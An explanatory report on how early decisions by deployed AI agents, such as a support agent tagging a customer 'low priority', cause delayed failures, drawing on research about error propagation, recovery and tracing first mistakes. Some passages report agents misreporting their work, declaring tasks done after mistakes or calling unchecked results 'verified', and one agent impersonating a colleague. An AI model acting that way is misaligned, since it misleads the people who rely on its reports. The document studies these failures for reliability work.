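# How early decisions by deployed AI agents cause later harm

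## What is a delayed failure, and how can an early decision cause one?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, together with the software that keeps its records and carries out its actions. Companies already use agents for routine work with people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians and another that helps sales staff with customer care. Some agents deal with the same person repeatedly over weeks or months, so a decision made at the first contact can still affect the tenth.

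A delayed failure is harm that appears well after the decision that caused it, often in a later session, when the agent and the same person interact again. By then there may be no visible link between the harm and its cause. An invented but ordinary case shows how this can happen.

### A customer marked "low priority"

Suppose a company sells accounting software by subscription, and an AI support agent handles first contact with new customers. One customer sends a single line asking how to export invoices. The agent answers and marks the account "low priority", because the company wants every new account sorted by priority. The customer is trying out the software for a firm of four hundred people but saw no reason to mention it.

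Over the following months the customer writes five or six more times. The program that routes requests reads the label and puts each message at the back of the queue. Another agent, which sends discount offers, skips low-priority accounts. When the customer reports a bug that blocks the trial, the agent on duty looks at the label and decides not to pass the report to an engineer. Late in the year the customer moves to a competitor, and the company's records describe them as a low-priority account that asked for little before leaving.

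The problem starts when an agent makes an early decision on little evidence. A one-line message could come from a student, a sole trader or a corporate buyer, and the agent has little to go on except length and tone. *When AI decisions create customer friction*, from the trade publication MarTech, describes the same pattern in sales to businesses, where a large account with low early engagement might be labelled "cold". MarTech gives no numbers to support this illustration, though, and there is decent evidence that quick judgments can work well.

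Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, trained a language model to decide whether to abandon a sales call after 60 or 90 seconds. They used 11,627 calls from a European telecommunications firm. On calls held back for testing, the model kept 130 of 132 sales and cut total call time by 36%. The human salespeople did worse, apparently because they relied on a few striking phrases such as "I'm not interested". Making an early decision with little information is therefore not in itself a mistake. But the researchers could count the two lost sales only because the salespeople had stayed on those calls.

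The way the agent records its judgment is more worrying than the judgment itself. When deciding, the agent may well reason that this is probably a small account, though it is too early to tell. But the database field accepts only "low", "medium" or "high", so the agent can't record its doubt there.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested a closely related problem. In their scenarios, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking, and the user either accepts or moves on. When a matching case later arises, the agent should act if the user accepted and ask otherwise. Across four models and four memory systems, no combination handled both versions of a scenario correctly more than 23% of the time. Giving one agent the text of the old proposals, without saying whether the user had accepted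 them, raised its rate of unauthorised action from 26% to 53%.

The result calls for caution because most of the models were small and fast, and storage explains only part of it, since agents that had the full conversation also did badly. Still, the content of a judgment could plausibly survive while its standing is lost.

The label's role also changes once other programs read it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, distinguishes stored items that serve as evidence from those that work as policies or commitments. "Low priority" began as a guess about a customer, but the routing program applies it as a rule about what the customer gets. Because of this treatment, the customer learns to expect slow answers and stops asking.

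### Where a label can sit

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that assembles the model's input, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. The model generally keeps no information about a particular customer between calls. It works from its context, the text that the harness gives it each time.

Tools let the agent act on other systems, for instance by looking up an account or sending an email. Persistent memory holds notes that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. The customer database belongs to the company, and staff and other programs also use it.

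These parts work in a loop. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that observes its surroundings, plans using remembered context, acts, updates its memory, and then repeats the cycle. A run is one continuous piece of this work, from instruction to end. A label can enter the loop at several points, and how long it lasts depends a good deal on where it enters.

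| Place | What the label looks like there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A remark in the agent's working text, such as "probably a small account" | Until the run ends, or sooner if the harness trims the text |
| Persistent memory | A note about the customer | Until something edits or deletes it |
| Customer database | A value in a field | Until someone changes the field |
| Message to another agent | A phrase in a handover summary | As long as the receiving agent keeps it |
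| Model weights | A tendency to treat similar customers alike | Until retraining, and only if the company trains on its old records |

The same label can be stored in several of these places, so correcting the database field may leave the old label in a summary or a note.

A single stored record can by itself change what an agent does. *StateWise* (2026) reports a controlled test that varied only whether one record was correct or corrupted, keeping the task, the starting workspace, the safety rules and all other memories the same. The corrupted record substantially impaired the agent's performance and led to unsafe actions. It is therefore reasonable to treat the label as a cause of the later treatment, not just a record of the agent's first impression.

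### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers distinguish between a bad decision, a wrong entry and the resulting damage, all of which are called a "mistake" in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error.

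In the example, the fault is the step where the agent chose "low priority" based on one message. The error is the value in the database. The failure begins when the customer first gets worse service than they should, perhaps a reply that takes three days. The lost account is a consequence of that failure, and probably the only part the company will notice.

For most of the time it exists, the label is what Avižienis and colleagues call a latent error, one that is present but undetected. It triggers no alert because "low" is a valid entry. Wang and colleagues at Villanova University see this as a general difficulty with agents, because an integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact but not that it is correct. Correctness depends on the item's origin and meaning.

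Many errors never turn into failures. A system may never use the faulty part of its state, or may overwrite it first. If the customer never writes again, the label never causes a delay. Redundancy can also help, even when nobody planned it. If an account manager phones every new customer in the second week, that call might well reveal the four hundred employees. If the company later hands the calls to an agent that starts by reading the label, it unknowingly loses this safeguard.

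Under these definitions, later agents can look blameless because a failed component's bad output reaches the next component as a fault from outside. The agent that declined to call an engineer correctly followed a label that was wrong. The first mistake in a run is the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence available at that step. An inherited mistake is a wrong step that follows from an earlier one and involves no new error. Someone who inspects only the decision not to call an engineer will find an inherited mistake and may adjust the wrong agent.

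It is sometimes unclear whether the label was a mistake. If, say, nine in ten customers who open with a single short line run small accounts, "low priority" was a reasonable guess, even though it was wrong about this customer. The agent's error was then to store the guess as a settled fact and set no date to review it. The company's rules may also be at fault. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows a specification that did not adequately describe the system's purpose. A rule that low-priority customers wait three days would be such a specification if the company's aim was to keep good customers.

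### Why counting steps misses the point

Researchers use the term "long-horizon" for tasks in which early actions matter much later. Counting a task's steps can overstate or understate its horizon.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives the example of an agent that takes 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part. Wang and colleagues prefer to count the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need, which is eight for buying wireless headphones under a price limit on a website. Even this count is hard to compare across settings. They note that a robot may reliably move a single block but fail completely when a task needs three moves in sequence, while web agents can handle tasks with similar counts.

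A task with few steps can also have effects long after it ends. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, and kept the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The survey ran in 2025 and agents have become more independent since, but a support session would still often involve only reading the message, looking up the account and replying. Judged by step count, none of the agents that deal with the low-priority customer would be long-horizon.

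Wang and colleagues at Villanova propose a better criterion, under which a task is long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. In one of their examples, an agent at a simulated software company needed information from a colleague. It renamed its account to match the colleague's name, sent its question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two determined how the run ended.

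On this criterion, the customer relationship is long even if no session exceeds five steps. Ding and colleagues similarly define always-on agents by whether their present behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions. An agent that runs once a day can therefore qualify, but one that runs all day and resets after each request does not.

Some of the relevant state is outside the computer. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, criticises marketing systems that treat each decision as a separate short-term problem, because customer behaviour is "not memoryless". How a company treats customers now affects their later trust, fatigue and sensitivity to price. Even if the company deletes every copy of the label, the customer may still remember the slow replies.

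### Spread within a run and across sessions

Within one run, a wrong belief stays in the agent's context and later steps build on it, as happened with the agent that waited 81 turns. Such a mistake can be serious, but the context is lost when the run ends, so the belief survives only if the agent wrote it down or changed something in the outside world. The full record of the run, called its trajectory, also includes every step from the mistake to the bad result, so an investigator can at least try to trace the result back to the mistake.

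When the work spans several sessions, however, each new run starts with a fresh context and loads the stored label. Its trajectory contains the words "low priority" but may contain nothing about the one-line message that led to them, so the run looks fine when judged alone. Ding and colleagues point out more generally that tests built around one self-contained task cannot detect an action that is wrong only because of what an earlier session left behind.

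*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between errors that propagate and errors that reproduce. An old error propagates when it affects later behaviour, and reproduces when that behaviour then feeds into a new stored rule. Suppose the support agent reviews its year and records that customers who open with a short question rarely buy much. They bought little because the agent had neglected them, but the new rule extends the mistake to people who had no part in the original conversation.

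### When an early guess becomes dangerous

Most early guesses do no lasting damage. A guess is most dangerous when many later steps reuse it, little corrects it, and feedback on it comes late or never.

The example shows reuse, since routing, offers and escalation all depended on one field. Correction is weak when the agent keeps the label despite later evidence against it. A study by Wang and colleagues at Villanova gives reason to expect this. Most of the 95 failed runs they examined contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. Pan and colleagues found that agents used in insurance get feedback only through delayed real consequences, such as financial losses or held-up approvals for patients. The support agent's feedback may be worse, because low renewal rates among neglected customers would seem to confirm the labels.

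A decision can lack feedback without affecting any later step. In live use, the sales-call model of Manzoor and colleagues would get no feedback on which abandoned calls would have ended in a sale. But each decision covers a single call, and no later step in their design uses it.

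## How do mistakes spread through one long run, and can they be traced?

In the simplest model of a long run, each of n steps is right with the same probability p and no step affects another, so all n are right with probability pⁿ. Under this model, an agent that gets 97% of its steps right would complete 30 steps without a mistake about 40% of the time (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40).

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to show that the longest task a model can finish at a chosen success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, 97% accuracy per step allows about 23 steps, and 99% allows about 69. Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes accuracy stays the same regardless of what happened in earlier steps and that the model never corrects a mistake.

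Recovery is easy to add to the calculation. If an agent recovers in a share r of the runs in which it makes a mistake, its overall success rate becomes pⁿ + r(1 − pⁿ). With pⁿ at 40%, an agent that recovers in 72% of those runs has an overall success rate of 83%, and one that recovers in 19% has a rate of 51%. (Both recovery rates come from real agents, described below.) Dependence between steps is harder to add because it requires data on which steps went wrong and what came after them.

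### What annotators found in 2,518 runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled such data from 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 were tasks in a Linux terminal (which the researchers call "computer use"), 565 were repairs to real software, and 102 were analyses of biological data. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200.

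Annotators were to mark a step as an error only if it met three conditions. It had to be a decision that changed something, so reading a file didn't count. It had to be wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. It also had to lead the agent away from any path that could still solve the task. Annotators can't have applied the third condition very strictly, since 343 runs succeeded despite a marked error.

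Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had good agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was (0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement). For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also checked labels for every step against existing datasets.

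After their first mistake, agents failed the task 69.5% of the time. In 38.5% of these runs, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning, and in 72.6% it kept issuing actions or declared the task done. All three happened together in only 13.7% of runs. The figures on noticing and persisting rely on a language model's reading of the runs. Without an error message, agents caught their own mistakes about one time in seven.

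A silent failure is one whose final state shows no error or warning. Rahman and colleagues counted a failed run as silent if annotators had labelled its last step correct, and about 84% of failed software and terminal runs met that test. "Correct" here means sensible given what the agent knew, so submitting the work counts as correct if the agent believes it has finished. Even so, the figure suggests that anyone who checks only how a run ended will miss many failures.

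Counting errors can also mislead engineers about what to fix. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. Many of the faulty actions resulted from earlier mistakes, so an engineer who fixed the most frequent error would often leave its cause in place. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues found a compatible pattern in more than 3,100 runs across web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. Planning and memory failures came to dominate as they made the tasks longer.

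The first mistake in a run does not always come early, though. In the runs Rahman and colleagues chose for their benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7 in terminal work, where the median run had 24 steps, and at step 14 in software work, where the median run had 23. Wang and colleagues at Villanova cite another set of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. The terminal data fit that description better than the software data do.

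### A chain with two states

The step labels also show that errors tend to follow errors, a dependence that pⁿ leaves out. In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These numbers define a chain with two states, "last step right" and "last step wrong". The agent goes wrong with probability a after a right step and probability b after a wrong step. In the long run, moves into the wrong state must balance moves out of it. If w is the long-run share of wrong steps, then (1 − w)a = w(1 − b), which gives w = a / (a + 1 − b).

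| | Software work | Terminal work |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps, from the chain | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps in the data | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| 30-step runs with no wrong step, from the chain | 40% | 20% |
| Runs with no wrong step in the data | 54% | 55% |

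When errors cluster, the average error rate understates both how many runs are error-free and how many errors the others contain. If 4.8% of steps were wrong and the errors fell independently, only about 23% of 30-step runs would have no errors. In the chain, 40% have none, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs.

The chain predicts the overall share of wrong steps well, but this is a weak test because almost any long sequence with those values of a and b would have a similar share. It is less accurate on a harder test, predicting how many runs contain no wrong step. In terminal work, it predicts 20% for 30-step runs, but the real share was 55%, with an average run length of 31 steps. The gap is smaller in software work, and variation in run length may explain much of it, since short runs are more often free of wrong steps. That variation can hardly explain the wider gap in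 terminal work.

The chain also does not account for past mistakes once the agent takes a correct step. A streak of wrong steps lasts 1/(1 − b) steps on average, which is 1.7 in software work and 2.4 in terminal work. After that, the agent's modeled odds of another mistake are the same as if it had made none. Yet most runs with a mistake still failed. An agent can return to sensible steps while the damage stays in a file, a setting or a belief, as happened with the "low priority" label.

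Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, measured separately whether an agent's actions were valid and whether the picture of the task implied by those actions was accurate. They reconstructed that picture and compared it with the benchmark's record of the true state. Agents kept taking valid actions after the picture had become wrong. In a set of general research questions, the gap between the two measures was widest when agents drew intermediate conclusions.

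### Does one mistake cause the next?

Rahman and colleagues interpret the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% as errors spreading, with a wrong step making the next step nearly 14 times as likely to be wrong. But the same jump could appear even if no step influenced any other.

Suppose nine runs in ten are easy, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and one in ten is hard, with a 60% chance. Errors within each run are independent. Across all runs, the next step is wrong 3.5% of the time after a correct step and 52% of the time after a wrong one, because a wrong step is a sign that the run is probably hard. The surplus of clean terminal runs in the table suggests a similar pattern, with errors concentrated in particular tasks or in weaker models' runs. So part of the jump is probably not causal, but we can't tell how much from step labels alone.

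Inserting errors can separate the two explanations, because the researcher decides which runs contain a mistake. Sinha and colleagues did this with a deliberately simple task. A model gets a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

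Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Some of the decline came from the length of the history alone, but very large models were almost perfectly accurate when the history was error-free and still got worse when it contained errors. One explanation is that language models learn to continue text plausibly, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

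Models that reason at length before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents use such models, so this narrow form of it may matter less than it did. Two simpler remedies had mixed results. Asking models to recheck their earlier work used up their context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this suits only tasks where older turns don't matter.

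Sinha and colleagues counted only new errors, so their results don't show that reasoning stops earlier errors from spreading. They scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A total that is off by 12 stays off by 12 through any number of correct additions, so an inherited mistake can persist while every later turn is scored as correct.

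Models seem to have trouble carrying a total forward. They did nearly perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, but their accuracy fell when they had to keep a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that, on a related task, inserted blocks of text harmed accuracy far more on a counter that the model reread and updated at every step than on the work within a step.

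Gurram (2026) tested more directly whether later steps inherit an early error in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. Agents answered requests using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In half of the paired runs, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and swapped one detail for a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London or a different patient's number. The agent then saw the result of the altered call and carried on.

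Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the rise was 44.7 points, though Gurram treats this figure as descriptive because it depends on what happened in the altered runs. The starting rate was high because the models were older and the prompt left out the format of the tools' inputs. The two runs in each pair differ only in the inserted detail, so that detail caused the 22-point rise.

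Gurram also had three language models grade the same answers, and by their grades the inserted error raised the failure rate by only 2.5 points. The graders had a description of each task but not the correct values, so they accepted fluent answers about the wrong city. A company that grades its support agents this way would probably miss this kind of mistake.

An early planning error can do even more damage. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model questions that it could answer only by moving through a network of linked facts. Some opening moves looked attractive but led to poor regions of the network. Three different planning strategies did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all three failed when they forced a bad one. A first step can therefore determine the outcome, but the researchers deliberately built in the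 misleading moves, so we can't infer how often ordinary tasks contain them.

Together, the experiments leave little doubt that a mistake can cause later failures. They don't show how much of the 11- to 14-fold jump is causal, because each measures something other than the chance that the next step is wrong. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning.

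### Why feedback decides recovery

The software agents in Rahman and colleagues' data overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time and still solved 72% of those tasks. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake and solved only 19%. Within each kind of work, agents that noticed the mistake and agents that didn't had recovery rates within two percentage points of each other.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software work, tests expose errors and confirm repairs, even if the agent never identifies what it did wrong. Terminal tasks often lack such a check, so the agent may detect that something is wrong but can't confirm whether its next attempt has fixed it.

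This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not an experiment. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, and Rahman and colleagues call the contrast directional.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the feedback directly. Their agent, built on a fairly small model, did household tasks in a text-based simulation. Partway through a run, the researchers replaced what the agent saw with an outdated view. They then split the run into two branches and gave the agent a fresh look at its surroundings in only one.

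The fresh look made some runs succeed that would otherwise have failed, so better feedback does cause recovery, at least here. But the interruption also made some runs fail that would otherwise have succeeded. A program that chose when to offer the fresh look raised overall success from 70.3% to 73.3%, and the gain reached 9.3 percentage points when the view was more badly out of date.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) report more optimistic evidence on recovery in *When to Intervene?* They examined 1,403 errors by agents working in browsers and desktop programs, and found that the agents corrected 725 of them (52%), often within a few steps. That is well above the 30.5% of runs that recovered in Rahman and colleagues' data, but Duan and colleagues counted an error as recovered once the agent had removed that particular obstacle, even if it did not finish the task.

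Many of these errors were also easy to see. In one run, an agent trying to enter a departure airport typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead. It noticed at the next step and soon returned to the airline's page. An agent that wrongly marks a promising customer "low priority" gets no such sign that it has made a mistake.

### Can anyone find the first mistake?

If agents seldom correct their own mistakes, a person or another model might find where a run went wrong by reading its log afterwards. The 2025 benchmark Who&When tested whether language models could do this for failed runs. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models identified the step where the run went wrong only 14.2% of the time.

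Rahman and colleagues repeated the exercise with six stronger models. They built a benchmark, TRAVERSE, from 1,423 of their runs and asked each model to identify the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in software work, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest in terminal work, at 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.2% in software work.

GPT-5.5 located the mistake to within three steps in 49% of software runs, which would save an engineer a good deal of reading. The best score was much higher on the science runs, at 63%, though those runs averaged only about ten steps.

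Deciding whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed software runs, but about two in five of the software runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 missed roughly two-thirds of the flawed software runs.

These scores cover only runs in which annotators marked a first mistake. They marked none in about 43% of all failed runs, and in half of the failed software runs, because the failure built up through several weak decisions. A tool that must name one step will still do so for these runs, even though no single step explains the failure.

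Models seem able to learn to find the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled software and terminal runs. They first trained it on written analyses that matched the human labels, then on its own attempts, rewarding correct verdicts.

Because most steps are correct, the reward had to discourage Scout from labeling every step correct. The researchers multiplied its accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong steps, so this shortcut earned a step score of zero on a flawed run. Averaging the two would have given it half marks. They report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the far larger models do, including in scientific work, which it was not trained on.

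They also used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On a set of terminal tasks, this raised the success rate to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On software repairs the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. This method can't be used on a customer's first contact, though, because the company gets only one attempt.

High scores from trained tracers warrant some suspicion. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined three other benchmarks, two of which include errors that researchers had inserted. In one part of a successor to Who&When, a simple word-counting program found every faulty step by processing each step separately, so it could not have been checking for contradictions with earlier steps. Inserting the errors had evidently left traces in the wording.

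Models trained on those labels scored almost 100%, but their accuracy dropped by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error. Untrained models lost at most 9 points but started much lower, with Claude Sonnet 5 finding 57% of the errors. On another benchmark, the word-counting approach found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones.

Scout learned from natural mistakes, so it should not rely on the traces left by inserting mistakes. It may still have learned other shortcuts, and Xu and Gao did not audit it.

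*SIRCA* (2026) describes another method, which starts from a user's negative feedback and works back through the run to the source of the error. This makes sense when users complain, but the method has nothing to start from when a user gives up without complaining.

### Replaying a run from an altered step

Reading a trajectory can only suggest a cause. To test it, an investigator can restore the run to just before the suspect step, change that step, let the agent continue, and compare the outcomes. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this to agents that search for documents, deleting one of the ten documents the agent saw at one step and rerunning everything after it. The earlier part of the run stays identical, so the deletion is the only planned difference.

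A rerun can also differ from the original by chance, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and the rerun makes all the later choices again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) identifies this as a confound, since a new ending may be due to luck at a later step. Investigators can deal with this by running both versions many times, or by removing the randomness, as Xiao and colleagues did with their paired branches.

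How the experimenter alters the step also matters. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends having the agent make the decision again, and warns against removing it, because a run with a missing step is unlike anything the agent would normally encounter. In software work, *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) requires the experimenter to reset the code and obtain the real result of the new action. Making up a plausible result changes what the agent saw, which is a different test.

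*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that a step may have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changes later decisions. For example, storing the label "low" in a database field does nothing to a customer by itself. If an investigator changed the label but kept the later decisions as they were, the label would look harmless. To see its effect, the investigator has to rerun the routing program and the later agents.

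Bonagiri and colleagues used replay to repair failed runs. For each step in a failed run, a model proposes three small corrections, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs this way, or 42.7%. On three of their four sets of tasks, though, they had a model predict the result of the rerun instead of carrying it out.

Replay finds steps at which a change would have helped, but calling such a step "responsible" can be misleading, because a late correction may rescue a run even though the real mistake came much earlier. If a manager phones a neglected customer in month ten and saves the account, it doesn't follow that the failure began in month ten. To find the first mistake, an investigator still has to ask which of those steps was wrong on the evidence available at the time.

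### How far this applies to customer work

Most of this evidence comes from code, terminals and puzzles, but some is closer to customer service. Song and Cai included a simulated shop in which an agent handles requests under company rules and changes records in a database. Errors there clustered in time more than independent errors would. Gurram's tests, which used retail orders and medical appointments, show that a wrong but valid detail can carry through to the answer. Inherited mistakes can reasonably be expected in customer service, but the rates from software or terminal runs shouldn't be assumed to apply there.

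The 72% recovery rate in software work is probably a poor guide to how often support agents recover, partly because they have no test suite that fails when they misjudge a customer. The 19% rate from terminal work may be closer, although even a terminal task has a definite goal that someone can check at the end.

The pⁿ formula is also a poor guide to short sessions. If five steps are each 97% reliable, all five go right about 86% of the time. But if one of them writes a lasting label, the agent's reliability at that step matters most, and it is hard to estimate from an average over all steps.

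Replay is more limited here because a company can rerun only its own side of the exchange, not the customer's. It can give the agent the original message again and see how often the agent chooses "low", or show the escalation agent the same bug report with the label changed. These tests would show whether the label alters the company's decisions, but not whether the customer would have stayed. They also require a record of exactly what each agent saw, which many companies may not have kept.

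The models are also getting old. The software and terminal runs in Rahman and colleagues' data came from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Gurram's models were older still. Current models finish much longer tasks, so they must make fewer mistakes, recover from more of them, or both. The step-to-step rates could be quite different today.

Using a more capable model will probably help least with mistakes like the "low priority" label. A better model is more likely to notice a failed command or an impossible date, but it has no more reason than a weaker one to doubt an entry that looks valid.

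## Why does an early label survive evidence against it?

A label such as "low priority" deserves some weight in later decisions, because the agent that chose it had a reason. The right weight depends on the evidence behind the label, and in simple cases it can be calculated exactly with Bayes' rule.

Suppose 30% of new customers turn out to be low value, and low-value customers are three times as likely as others to open with a one-line question. That factor of three is the likelihood ratio. Before the first message, the odds that a customer is low value are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. A one-line question triples the odds to about 1.29, a probability of 56%, so the agent has slightly more reason to write "low" than not.

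A second agent that opens the account later may find the label, a handover note describing the customer as "probably small", and the original message. All three come from the same one-line question, so the probability is still 56%. If the agent treats two of them as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by three twice and arrives at 79%. If it counts all three, it arrives at 92%. This mistake, called double counting, raises the agent's confidence without any new evidence.

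Double counting also makes the label harder to overturn with later evidence. Suppose the customer then asks about separate log-ins for a finance team, and customers who are not low value are five times as likely to ask this as those who are.

| Times the agent counts the first message | Probability of low value before the new question | After the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Once (correct) | 56% | 20% |
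| Twice | 79% | 44% |
| Three times | 92% | 70% |

An agent that has counted the first message only once should now drop the label. If it has counted that message three times, it will still rate the label as probably right, even if it gives the new question its full weight.

The database field has no room for the original doubt, and losing that doubt has a similar effect. A later agent that reads "low" as 95% certain would still be 79% certain after the question about log-ins. If it takes the label as a settled fact, no evidence can lower its confidence, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of 100%.

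### Can models avoid counting the same evidence twice?

The strongest recent models can avoid double counting evidence if they know which pieces share a source. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how much reports from the same source shared errors, and told the models how much they did. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were independent, 1.70 or 1.27 in two intermediate cases, and one if they were copies.

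In the intermediate cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights to within a hundredth of a report. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model running without extended reasoning, gave three copies of one report the weight of about 2.9 reports. Starting from even odds, that would raise confidence to about 86% when only 65% was justified.

Telling an agent to count each source only once is safe only if someone already knows that the reports repeat each other. Opus and Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases where the reports were independent, and their answers got worse because they threw away good evidence. Haiku's answers also got worse in those cases, but they improved when the reports were copies.

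A support agent usually doesn't know that the priority label came from the message further down the page, because nothing in the priority field indicates it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents sharing a model or an upstream tool may supply much less independent information than one would expect from three messages. It also reports that models more readily adopt an outside error if it matches an answer they already find plausible. A one-line message makes "low priority" plausible, so an agent may readily accept that label even when it is wrong.

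### Evidence that nobody used

An agent can also have the evidence it needs and fail to act on it. Wang and colleagues at Villanova looked for this in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run.

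In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checking agent, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

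Agents sometimes responded to signs of trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong belief or plan. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form.

These figures come only from failed runs, so they leave out any agent that noticed the contradiction, dropped its belief and finished the task. We therefore can't conclude that agents ignore contrary evidence 88% of the time. No agent in the sample fully corrected itself, but that is partly because the researchers chose only failures. Many agents do recover, as the software repairs in the previous section showed.

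Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one under a written protocol. Wang and colleagues did not compare its annotations with those of humans using the same protocol. They did compare the steps where Claude said the faults began with the "decisive" steps that people had previously marked in the 88 runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11, and the researchers checked those 11 by hand. The comparison supports the finding that faults begin early, but it doesn't test whether the evidence really contradicted the error.

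A controlled experiment avoids that difficulty because the researchers know the right answer. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built artificial gene networks, each with one hidden fault, and let seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, run experiments to find it. Agents ran at least one experiment that could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation in 91% of the sessions where such experiments were possible. They named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions, even though they typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing the useful result.

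Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models varying amounts of help. When given two possible causes, the result expected from each and the actual result, most models chose the correct cause almost every time. When given the expected results, models also found the decisive result in a full experimental log with 88% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 74% when the models had to work out the expected results themselves.

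One reason an early label may survive is that the agent can answer later messages without treating them as evidence about the label. To use a message as evidence, the agent has to consider whether a small customer or a large one would be more likely to send it. A request to import twelve thousand invoices looks like an ordinary import question until the agent makes that comparison.

An agent may not change its answer even when it sees that new evidence conflicts with it. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. On turns where the new information weakened the conclusion, GPT-5-mini recognised this 95.4% of the time but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time.

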